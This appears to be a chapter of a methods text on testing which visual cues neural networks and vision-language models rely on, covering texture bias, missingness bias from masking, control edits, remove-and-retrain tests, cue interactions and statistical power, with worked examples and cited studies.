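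In the driving experiment, reversing the clips tested preference because it made frame order conflict with the bend of the path. Shuffling the frames tested dependence.

Part of the original claim therefore stands. On the cue-conflict images, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training gave more texture answers than shape answers. Hermann and colleagues found the same with networks they had trained themselves, and the result also holds when networks can choose among all 1,000 categories. It is less clear how much of this texture bias comes from the networks and how much from the images. The bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The 81 per cent for the retrained ResNet-50 is firmer evidence that training matters, because both versions of the network received the same test images.

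These networks' preference for texture when cues conflict doesn't show that they recognise ordinary photographs by texture. The suppression results are evidence against that claim for the 16 easy categories, and weaker evidence against it for the full 1,000. But the filter left about half of the texture in place, so the results don't show that texture is unimportant.

### How reliable the cue was in training

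Geirhos and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues agree that the training images largely determine which cue a network prefers. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied in steps how reliably an added texture indicated the category of a training image. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and assigned each category its own artificial texture. They then laid a faint texture over each photograph, which matched the object's category with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.1 the texture carried no information about the category, and at *p* = 1 it always matched.

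They measured this reliability in bits. With *K* categories, the texture carries

*I* = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)]

bits of information about the category. For ten categories, that is 0 bits at *p* = 0.1, about 0.13 at 0.25, 0.74 at 0.5, 1.72 at 0.75 and 3.32 at 1. The information grows slowly at first, so a texture that matches a quarter of the time is still a very weak cue.

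Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks at each level of reliability and tested them on images in which object and texture conflicted. They then trained the networks further on images in which texture was a highly reliable cue.

| Reliability at first (*p*) | Object named, before further training | Texture named, before | Object named, after one epoch | Texture named, after one epoch |
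|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

At *p* = 0.25, the networks already classified images by texture more often than by object, even though the texture indicated the wrong class in three quarters of the training images. The faint but regular pattern was probably much easier to learn than the appearance of an object such as a frog. When the training images were blurred or otherwise degraded but the texture still indicated the correct class, the networks classified by texture 98.1 per cent of the time.

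One epoch of further training removed most of the advantage of starting with an unreliable texture, and after 48 epochs every network named the texture in every conflict. In a simpler task with handwritten digits, more of the advantage remained after one epoch. A small convolutional network that began at *p* = 0.25 still named the digit in 63.3 per cent of conflicts, compared with 12.5 per cent for one that began at 0.75. The title's emphasis on early reliability therefore needs qualifying, because an unreliable early texture delayed the networks' dependence on texture but later training mattered more.

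In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained a small classifier on each of seven fixed sets of image features, most of them from pretrained networks, and this time measured both preference and dependence. As *p* rose from 0.10 to 0.75, the share of conflicts in which the classifiers named the texture rose from 4.9 to 29.3 per cent, but accuracy with the texture removed fell only from 65.9 to 62.7 per cent. Using a suppression test alone, they would have missed most of the change in how the classifiers treated texture. Only at *p* = 1 did accuracy without the texture fall sharply, to 35.6 per cent, while the share of texture answers under conflict reached 85.5 per cent.

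The overlays are artificial, and Park and colleagues do not claim that such textures occur in CIFAR-10 itself. Natural textures are also harder to separate from the objects they belong to. But if one epoch can reverse a network's preference, the results of a test of cue use may no longer hold after further training.

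## When a manipulation changes more than the cue

Painting out a car's brake lights also adds paint to the image. If the imaginary network's estimate of the closing speed then falls from 5 to 3.5 metres per second, the cause may be the missing lights or the painted patches. The effect formula gives −1.5 in either case. Most of the experiments described so far have a similar problem. For example, shuffling image patches creates artificial edges, and shuffling video creates sudden jumps.

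### Inputs unlike the training data

A network can fail on an unfamiliar kind of image even when the image contains enough information to identify the object. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks to sort photographs into 16 categories. They trained each network on one kind of distortion and tested it on the others. The distortions included uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on uniform noise recognised objects in such images better than people did, but its accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance (6.25 per cent). A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better on uniform noise.

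More varied training did not solve this. Two more networks, each trained on eight kinds of distortion, did well on all eight but were right only 11 to 14 per cent of the time on the kind of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent, so the noisy images still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects. If an experimenter adds noise to hide the texture of objects and a network's accuracy falls to 12 per cent, the network may need texture, or the noise alone may have caused the failure while every cue the network uses was still in the image.

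Blanking part of an image can also change more than the cue. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With half of the patches black, a ResNet-50 answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton" far too often. These answers make some sense for a picture covered in black squares, but they are poor evidence of which cues the network used in the original photograph. The network's answers changed quickly even when the experimenters blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the object. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

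The bias also affects tools that explain a network's answers by removing parts of the input. One of them, LIME, repeatedly blanks different parts of an image and scores each part by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top-ranked parts matched between colours little more than random choices would have. When they blacked out the top-ranked parts, the network's answer changed about as quickly as when they blacked out parts chosen at random.

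Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found missingness bias in a network that classifies brain scans. When they put black squares over irrelevant regions of one scan, the answer changed from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by how far the mix of answers shifts:

bias = Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*p*)

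Here *p* is the share of unaltered images that the network assigns to a class, *q* is the share of masked images that it assigns to that class, and the sum runs over all classes. If the network labels 50 per cent of the original scans and 20 per cent of the masked ones "tumour", the bias is about 0.28 bits. Some of this shift could be correct, since a random mask sometimes covers the tumour. But the skew towards "healthy" remained when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

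This kind of bias is hard to notice because "healthy" is also the expected answer when the tumour has been successfully removed. An experimenter who blacks out the tumour and gets "healthy" might conclude that the network had used the tumour. To justify that conclusion, they would have to show that black squares elsewhere in the scan do not produce the same answer.

### A second cue changes too

Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues turned each image grey and reduced its contrast to 30 per cent. Errors on the noisy images could therefore come from the missing colour or the reduced contrast as well as from the noise. Missing colour and reduced contrast are unlikely to explain the errors of the network trained on every distortion except uniform noise, because it did well on grey images and on low-contrast images. The experimenters could not have told this from the noisy images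 alone.

Some side effects come from the cue itself. Playing a clip faster brings more of the road into view, and giving a stereo network the same image for both inputs signals that everything is infinitely far away. Other side effects depend on how the experimenter makes the edit. For example, painting out the brake lights makes the rear of the car darker, and the network may use that brightness.

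When an edit has to change a second cue, the experimenter can try to restore that cue another way. Suppose the network's estimate falls from 5 to 3.5 metres per second without the lights, and rises to 4.4 when the experimenter also brightens the rest of the car's rear to make up for the lost light. If the two effects simply add, brightness accounts for 0.9 of the original drop and the lights themselves for 0.6. Brightening the rear while leaving the lights on would test whether the effects add.

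### Traces of the edit

An edit can also leave marks that people do not notice. This may happen when researchers mirror a clip to reverse every cue to the direction of a turn. *Visual Chirality* (2020) describes networks that learned to tell mirrored photographs from originals. Some of the signs were visible, such as writing, watches and the buttoned side of a shirt collar. Others came from image processing, including JPEG compression and demosaicing, which fills in the colours that a camera's sensor does not record at each pixel.

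Training without mirrored images does not teach a network to associate these marks with mirroring, although the marks may still disturb its output. The problem is greater when the training data include edited images, because the network can then learn to use the marks as a cue, as the network that judged playback direction did with black borders.

The outline of a removed region is another such mark. If an experimenter cuts birds out of photographs, the holes are shaped like birds. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the removed area alone can reveal the object's category, and that this can strongly distort the score of a removal test.

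### A leftover cue in an isolation test

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network used the intended cue when the image also contained another. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, give an example from their own work. They wanted to know whether a network can tell closed outlines from open ones. People are believed to do this by linking line segments across the image, and the researchers expected the task to be hard for networks, which seem to process mainly local detail.

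Each image contained one main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, and several distractors made of one or two longer segments. A ResNet-50 trained on such images was right 99.95 per cent of the time, compared with 88.4 per cent for people. This result alone might suggest that the network had learned what a closed outline is.

Funke and colleagues then trained BagNet-33, a network that can only add up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide and so cannot follow an outline around the image. It still reached almost 90 per cent accuracy. Heat maps of its evidence showed that it relied on short segments with a free end. All the distractors had long segments, so a short one with a free end could belong only to an open main outline. The experimenters had designed the task to require a global cue but had left a local one in the images.

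This did not prove that ResNet-50 used the same cue, so Funke and colleagues tested both networks on images in which the distractors often had short segments too. BagNet-33 failed, whereas ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 cannot have depended heavily on short free ends. But on some of the 15 altered test sets, such as those with a different line width or colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance. A general grasp of closed outlines should not depend on line colour, though the new lines may have been too unfamiliar to the network. Funke and colleagues concede that it is as hard to prove that the network did not understand the concept as to prove that it did. Which cue ResNet-50 used therefore remains unknown.

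A network limited to small patches can be used to check images, just as single frames are used to check random-dot videos. A score above chance means that another cue is present, but not that the network under test uses it.

### Control edits

A control edit disturbs the input as much as the manipulation does but leaves the cue's message intact. If *c*(*x*) is the input after the control edit, the corrected effect is

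effect(*m*) − effect(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*m*(*x*ᵢ)) − *f*(*c*(*x*ᵢ))]

The cue's effect is the difference between the outputs for the two edited versions, because the output for the unaltered input cancels out. If patches of paint on the bumper lower the estimate from 5 to 4.6 metres per second, the paint probably caused 0.4 of the 1.5 lost in the original test, which leaves 1.1 for the lights. This assumes that paint lowers the estimate by the same amount in both places.

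A similar control is possible for slowed video. An experimenter can generate a frame halfway between each pair of consecutive recorded frames and show the network only the generated ones. A pixel with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the recording would have the values 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Every frame is artificial, but the speed is unchanged, so a change in the network's output would have to come from the interpolation.

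Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build the subtraction into their measure of how much a cue misleads a model. They tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The reliance of a model on a cue is

*R* = P(wrong after misleading edit) − P(wrong after control edit)

To measure reliance on the surrounding scene, the experimenters erased every instance of one object from each of 100 photographs, kept the things that usually appear with it, and asked the model whether the erased object was there. As a control, they used the same edited image and asked about an absent object with no connection to the scene. Suppose they erase the keyboard from a photograph of a desk. If the model reports a keyboard with a probability of 0.4 and a giraffe with a probability of 0.1, its reliance on the scene is 0.3. The subtraction removes the model's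 general tendency to say yes, as well as any damage from the edit that affects both questions equally. For written text, the misleading edit added a sentence denying that a visible object was present, and the control edit added a sentence confirming that it was.

Mohammad and Younis also measured the effect of editing itself on two of the smaller models. They filled in pieces of background that were as large as the object and away from all labelled objects, and called these placebo edits. The table gives the typical change in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of answering yes.

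| Edit | Question | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo edit | Is the object there? | 0.32 to 0.41 |
| Object erased | Is the object there? | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| Object erased | Is the scene indoors? | 0.17 to 0.26 |

If a model starts at 50 per cent, a change of 0.37 moves it to 59 or 41 per cent, and a change of 3.3 moves it to 96 or 4 per cent. Editing itself therefore had about a tenth of the effect of erasing the object. The low value for the indoor question shows that erasing the object did not disrupt the models' answers in general.

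Neither control can detect traces of the object that the eraser leaves behind, such as its shadow, because these traces affect only the question about that object. Mohammad and Younis checked for them with an object detector, which still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 photographs. Without these 20, the average reliance of 30 models on the scene fell from 0.274 to 0.228. So about a sixth of the measured reliance was due to poor erasing, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

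Incomplete removal may be a larger problem in medical images. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) erased lesions such as polyps and tumours from scans and asked models whether the lesion was there. One control used the same tool to fill a same-shaped area elsewhere in the image. Another filled a ring just outside the lesion, to test whether models respond to the location of the edit. Gurram's measure is the share of "absent" or "refer to a doctor" answers after erasing, minus the share after the control edit elsewhere. A model that always answers "absent" therefore scores zero, even though it raises no false alarms. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.269 and 0.470 and still reported 41 to 62 per cent of the erased lesions as present.

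Some of these answers may have been responses to signs of disease that were still visible after the erasure, rather than to the question alone. Two trainee doctors, who could hardly tell edited images from unedited ones, also reported a finding in 54.7 per cent of their readings of erased images. The evidence that models often answer from the question alone is better for colonoscopy, where the doctors' readings mostly indicated that the erasure had worked and the leading models still reported 45 per cent of the erased polyps.

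Control edits are also useful in training, because without them a network might learn to answer "absent" whenever it detects an edit. Gurram reports that when images were edited with an unfamiliar tool, training with control edits reduced how often the network wrongly answered "absent" from 43 per cent to between 16 and 23 per cent.

Other controls test the editing program. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the program received 500 images and was instructed to change nothing. The answers of Qwen3.5-9B, the model under test, shifted much less than when the program removed an object. This rules out effects of passing an image through the program, but not effects of filling the hole left by a removed object, because the control images never had one.

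*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats a whole experiment on 19 models with a second, very different editing program. The gap between people and models remained, so it did not depend on the peculiarities of one program. This check would still miss errors that both programs make.

Another option is to edit twice. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* for reward models, which score the quality of written text. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, then rewrites the result to change it back. Both rewritten versions contain traces of the rewriting, so comparing them cancels much of its effect. In the driving example, one would paint out the brake lights, paint them back in, and compare the two edited images instead of using the original.

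The same logic applies to edits of a network's activations. In every case, a control accounts only for the side effects it shares with the manipulation, so experimenters have to think of those side effects before they design the control.

### Retraining tests

Retraining on the manipulated images removes the unfamiliarity altogether. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test which heat maps identify the pixels that matter. They ranked the pixels of every image by a heat map, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour in both the training and the test images, and trained five new networks on the modified training images. They rated a heat map higher when the new networks lost more accuracy.

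On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of the original images correctly. When 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information had survived, so the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what the replaced pixels contained. Many common heat maps did no better than random selection in this test.

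The new networks may have learned different cues from the original network, so unfamiliarity may not explain all of the 63 points between the two results. The original network could have relied on fine texture, which random replacement destroys, while the new ones relied on broad patches of colour, which survive it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the heat map.

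An artificial data set in their paper shows how much this can matter. It has 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the answer:

**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + ε/10

The answer depends on whether *z* is positive, and **a** is zero for the other 12 features. ε is independent noise. The disturbance *η* is a single random number for each example that enters all 16 features with different strengths. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy soon fell, but retrained models kept their accuracy until informative features were removed too. They take this as an argument for retraining.

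The opposite reading is also possible, because the best linear model for these data gives weight to the uninformative features, which help it subtract *η*. Suppose three features have the values *z* + *η*, *η* − *z* and *η*. One model subtracts the third feature from the first and gets *z*. If we set the third feature to zero, this model gets *z* + *η* instead and makes errors. A new model trained without the third feature can still get *z* by taking half the difference between the first two. Setting the third feature to zero therefore correctly shows that the original model used it, even though retraining shows that the task does not need it.

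Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a heat map marks the outline of each object, removing those pixels leaves a grey outline, and the new network could do well by recognising it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores also have a persistent bias related to how blurry a heat map is.

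For these reasons, ROAR is better suited to questions about a data set. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR, describes the results as more an indicator of the key features in the data than a measurement of one model.

### Gentler edits and natural comparisons

A gentler edit needs less correction. Vision transformers allow an especially clean form of removal because they turn each patch of the image into a separate list of numbers, called a token. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the patches they wanted to remove, so the network received no black squares. It mostly kept its original answers even with large parts of the image missing, and when an answer changed, the new one was usually related to the object. Convolutional networks do not allow this kind of removal because they need a complete grid of pixels. Researchers can still give a transformer black squares, as Sridhar and colleagues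 did with their network for brain scans.

An experimenter who has access only to a model's outputs may be able to correct those outputs. Sridhar and colleagues fit a correction that turns the output scores *z* for a masked image into *Wz* + *b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that the corrected answers match the network's answers to the unmasked images as closely as possible. In their tests, this reduced the bias and improved explanations from LIME. However, some of the masks used for fitting cover the tumour, so the correction also compensates for the loss of a real cue. For a test of cue use, fitting the correction only on masks that leave the cue visible would be safer.

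Many experimenters now fill a removed region with generated content instead of black. The fill usually looks natural, but it may introduce new content to the image, so this method still needs the controls described above.

Unedited images avoid these problems. Mohammad and Younis tested whether reliance measured on edited pictures predicts mistakes on ordinary photographs. They asked 18 models 558 questions about objects that a scene suggested but did not contain. Models that relied more on the scene reported more of these absent objects (rank correlation 0.78). They also tested nine models that had not been used to design the measure, using photographs of objects with a real sticker naming something else. Models that relied more on a pasted word showed a larger increase in errors (correlation 0.93).

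The edits were better at ranking the models than at predicting how often they would fail. On one group of unedited photographs, a score that combined reliance with ordinary errors predicted an average error of 37 per cent, but the actual average was 7.8 per cent. The kind of edit also mattered, since reliance on sentences that deny an object correlated negatively (−0.50) with errors caused by stickers. A model can follow a written name and disregard a written denial, so it makes little sense to speak of its reliance on text in general.

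Natural images rarely differ in just one feature. For example, videos with lit brake lights also contain more traffic and junctions than videos without them. An experimenter with a car can film the same approach twice, once with the lights on and once with them off. A driving simulator can produce pairs that are identical apart from the lights, but if the network was trained on real footage, simulated video may differ from what it was trained on.

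### A procedure for testing a claim

Someone who suspects that a network uses a particular cue can proceed as follows, with the brake lights as an example.

1. Before running anything, write down the cue, the kind of input and the expected change. "Without lit brake lights, the estimated closing speed in daytime traffic will fall" is specific enough to turn out false.
2. List what else the edit changes, such as brightness, contrast or the sharpness of edges, and measure these on the edited clips. Restore what can be restored.
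3. Check that the removal worked. Show the edited clips to people, or run a separate detector on them, and exclude those in which the lights still seem to be on.
4. Make a control edit of the same size with the same tool on every clip, for example on the bumper. Report the difference between the two edited versions along with its spread across clips.
5. Examine the outputs themselves as well as their average. If very different clips now produce almost the same estimate, or a classifier gives the same few answers to everything, the input has probably become too unfamiliar.
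6. Repeat the test with an edit that has different side effects. Changing the lights in steps, or switching them on in clips where they were off, should move the estimate in the predicted direction.
7. If the claim is that the cue is sufficient, test the isolated version on a network that cannot access the cue. It should perform at chance.
8. Compare the result with unedited recordings in which the cue varies and as little else as possible does.
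9. Claim no more than the test covered. An effect that survives these steps supports the statement that this network uses brake lights in clips of this kind. A result from a retrained network supports only a statement about the task.

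## When a cue is used but its removal shows no effect

Suppose an experimenter paints out the brake lights and the imaginary network still estimates a closing speed of 5 metres per second. Even so, the network may have used the lights in the original clips and relied on the growing image of the car once the lights were gone. Or removing the lights may have changed the estimate by too little for the test to detect.

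### When another cue takes over

A classifier might use two cues, A and B, to choose between two equally common categories. The table gives its accuracy when an experimenter removes A, B, or both.

| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 95% | 93% |
| A removed | 94% | 50% |

Removing cue A alone lowers the classifier's performance by 1 point, and removing cue B alone lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 45. The cues are redundant, meaning that each can stand in for the other, so removing only one makes it seem that the classifier hardly needs it. When B is already absent, removing A lowers performance by 43 points.

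A factorial design tests every combination of cues, as this table does. It reveals the interaction, which is how much the effect of one cue depends on the other:

interaction = 95 − 94 − 93 + 50 = −42

If the effects added up, the last cell would be 92 and the interaction would be zero. Removing one cue at a time gives only the other three cells, which would be the same whether or not the cues interacted. The driving experiment was partly factorial because it combined changes of speed with changes of disparity. Speed had the same effect without disparity, which suggests that the two cues did not interact, though disparity may still have had an effect of its own.

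To get one number per cue, we can average over the orders in which the cues could be removed. A costs 1 point if it goes first and 43 if it goes second, an average of 22. B costs 2 or 44, an average of 23. The two averages add up to the 45 points lost. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) applies it to regions of radar images and gives the general formula:

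φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of cues, *v*(*S*) is the accuracy when only the cues in the set *S* are present, and the sum runs over all sets that leave out cue *i*. A full design needs 2ⁿ conditions, or 1,024 for ten cues.

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, so very different networks can have the same values. Here are three imaginary examples.

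| | Redundant cues | Independent cues | Both cues needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A removed | 94% | 73% | 52% |
| B removed | 93% | 72% | 51% |
| Both removed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Interaction | −42 | 0 | +42 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 22 and 23 | 22 and 23 | 22 and 23 |

If either cue were removed, the first network would still perform well and the third would fail, so experimenters should report all four accuracies along with any summary.

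Removing two cues together can have less effect than removing one. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) shows a photograph of a skunk that a network classified as a mouse after a change to either of two pixels, but as a skunk again after a change to both. This was probably because a single black pixel resembled an eye. An experimenter who changed only the pair would have missed that each pixel could affect the classification.

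In *Cue3D*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that texture and shading interact in systems that build a three-dimensional model of an object from one image. They rendered each object with its original texture and with four replacements, such as a checkerboard or plain grey. They rendered each version with and without the lighting that produces shading. Replacing the texture hardly affected the best systems as long as the shading was intact. Without shading, their errors grew, but less when the object kept its original texture, especially in one of the two collections of objects. If the researchers had only replaced textures, they might have concluded that these systems ignore texture. The unlit replacements may also have been less like the training images, which could explain part of the difference.

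Two misleading cues may also do less harm together than one would expect from each alone. *MiMu* (2025) describes tests with random backgrounds, random watermarks and both. Performance with both was often between the performance with each alone.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which training that discourages a network from using one shortcut makes it rely more on another. This is another reason not to infer the original network's cues from a retrained one.

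### Too little room to change

When accuracy is close to its upper limit, removing a cue can have little effect on it even if the network uses that cue. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer are zero without either of two cues, and each cue adds 3. The probability of a right answer is then 50 per cent with neither cue, 95.3 with one and 99.8 with both. Removing one cue lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points if the other is present and by 45.3 if it is not. The loss in log-odds is 3 in both cases, so the smaller drop in accuracy does not show that the cues are redundant.

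A ceiling effect of this kind does not fully explain the redundancy in the first example. When we convert the accuracies to log-odds, removing A still lowers them by much less when B is present (0.19) than when B is absent (2.59). Experimenters can also avoid the ceiling by adjusting the task's difficulty, as Allen and colleagues did with their dot displays.

A network that already does badly has little room to get worse. Li and colleagues noticed that changing the style of the images hurt weaker systems less, and they attribute this to the limits of the error measure, not to robustness. The same problem appears in their results for meaningless shapes, which a program had assembled from simple parts. The error of LGM, the weakest system, was 83.0 for scanned household objects and 86.2 for these shapes, while the error of Trellis, one of the best, rose from 39.6 to 78.1. Because LGM's error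 was already high, its small increase is not evidence that it depends less on meaningful shapes than Trellis does.

Removing a distracting cue may also fail to help a model that is weak at the task. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a test of how models judge the number of objects in a picture, stronger models were 72.1 per cent accurate with coloured silhouettes. Removing shape as a cue raised their accuracy to 77.7 per cent, and removing colour raised it to 80.9 per cent. The weaker models stayed between 17 and 18 per cent in all three conditions. Shape and colour may have distracted them too, but their accuracy was too low for the test to show it.

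### Weak edits, opposite changes and coarse outputs

Sometimes the edit barely changes the cue. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* gives an extreme case where blacking out background pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit changes nothing, because the background is already black.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise a similar objection to the finding by Burgert and colleagues that convolutional networks depend more on shape than on texture. The smaller loss for texture may only mean that the edit left more of the useful information in place. To compare edits, they describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features. They then calculate *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The strength of an edit is

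SDI = 1 − *J*(edited) / *J*(original)

which is zero if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. At similar values of this index, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy when Jiang and colleagues blurred the images to suppress texture than when they warped them to disrupt shape. This is the opposite of the earlier result. However, they also disrupted shape by warping the images instead of shuffling patches, so the new scale may not be the only reason for the reversal. Their index also depends on the chosen features, which may not be the ones that the networks use.

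An average can hide changes in opposite directions. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test with questions about very brief events, reports that shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen 3.6-27B from 27.3 to 19.4 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on questions about whether an event was visible, from 28.9 to 29.6 per cent, but fell from 21.4 to 11.0 per cent on questions that required counting events. A test with only visibility questions would have suggested that the model ignores frame order.

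If the output is only a label, it may also be too coarse to show the effect of removing a cue. Measuring the shift in the probabilities, as Oh and colleagues did for tumour images, avoids this problem.

### How to argue that a cue is unused

Whether a test could have found an effect depends on its size. Suppose a manipulation turns *r* right answers into wrong ones and *w* wrong answers into right ones, out of *n*. The change in accuracy is (*w* − *r*)/*n*. If *r* and *w* are similar, its 95 per cent interval extends about

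1.96 √(*w* + *r*) / *n*

to either side. With 100 clips, of which ten change in each direction, the measured effect is zero, but the interval runs from −8.8 to +8.8 points. With 2,500 clips and the same proportions, it runs from −1.8 to +1.8.

In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) compared accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames for several models before and after further training. Of their 41 intervals, 38 included zero. But half of the intervals were at least 10.2 points wide, so many of these comparisons could not rule out an effect of 5 points. Sadhu and Cooper state that an interval containing zero does not establish equivalence. They also found a 12.4-point advantage for ordered frames in one trained model, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.0. Among 41 comparisons, about two would exclude zero by chance, so this result also needs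 repeating.

To argue that removing a cue has no meaningful effect, an experimenter first has to decide how large an effect would matter, preferably before the test. If that is 3 points, the whole interval must lie between −3 and +3. An interval from −8.8 to +8.8 is inconclusive, while one from −1.5 to −0.5 shows an effect that is probably real but too small to matter.

The experimenter also needs a positive control, a test of the same kind on a cue that the network certainly uses. *Moment-Video* nearly provides one. Shuffling the frames lowered three models' scores by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points, while removing the frames that showed the decisive events lowered them by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points on a subset of the questions. The second result confirms that the answers depend on what the frames contain, but it does not show that the test can detect a dependence on order. That requires questions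 that nobody can answer without knowing the order of the frames. *What Happens When* (2025) argues that many video tests lack such questions, because models can guess the usual course of events from isolated frames. More clips of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not supply those questions.

### Frame order in emotion recognition

Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, shuffled the frames of video clips and asked eight vision-language models to name the emotion. They used 495 clips from the MAFW collection, with 11 emotions, and 700 from DFEW, with seven. The models' scores hardly changed, while two specialist emotion classifiers, MAE-DFER and HiCMAE, lost 15 to 16 per cent of their macro-F1. Agarwal and colleagues take the vision-language models' result as proof that these models treat a video as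 an unordered bag of frames, and they attribute this to the models' architecture.

Such a conclusion requires models that score above chance before the frames are shuffled. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.09 on MAFW and 0.14 on DFEW. Video-LLaVA scored 0.087 on MAFW before shuffling and 0.081 afterwards, and it never correctly identified seven of the 11 emotions, so its result doesn't show whether it uses frame order. The table gives the scores on DFEW and the drop after shuffling as a share of each model's margin above guessing.

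| Model | Ordered | Shuffled | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 0.573 | 0.480 | 22% |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 0.565 | 0.480 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.601 | 0.578 | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.551 | 0.554 | none |
| InternVL-3.0 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 2% |
| EmotionQwen | 0.501 | 0.490 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.455 | 0.453 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.430 | 0.423 | 2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.297 | 0.271 | 17% |
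| Video-LLaVA | 0.165 | 0.153 | 55% |

Six of the eight models scored well enough on DFEW for a loss to show. The other two lost a large share of their low scores, but this could easily be chance, since LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, or about 11 clips. On MAFW, only Gemini did as well as one of the specialists. It scored 0.376 and lost 0.013, whereas MAE-DFER scored 0.360 and lost 0.056.

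The case is strongest for Qwen3-VL on DFEW, where it got two more clips right after shuffling. Agarwal and colleagues give no interval and do not say how many answers changed. The interval would extend 2.3 points to either side if a tenth of the clips switched between right and wrong, and 4.1 points if three tenths did. Either way, a true loss of 2 points of accuracy is plausible, but one as large as the specialists' (almost 9 points) is not. The scores for surprise are stronger evidence. Shuffling lowered HiCMAE's score from 0.571 to 0.248, but Qwen3-VL's only from 0.565 to 0.543.

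EmotionQwen's scores for some emotions changed more than its average score. Its score for disgust rose from 0.073 to 0.260, which requires about a dozen changed answers, and its score for sadness fell from 0.614 to 0.508. These changes show that EmotionQwen is sensitive to frame order, unless shuffling also changed which frames it received. That could happen if the experimenters shuffled a whole clip and the model then sampled only some of its frames.

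Sampling also complicates the other results. Agarwal and colleagues argue that models receive too few frames to catch expressions lasting a quarter to half a second. If so, the sampled frames may contain little useful information about order, and shuffling them cannot show whether a model would use such information if it were available. The specialists are only a partial positive control, because they are different networks and the abrupt jumps between shuffled frames may have hurt their performance.

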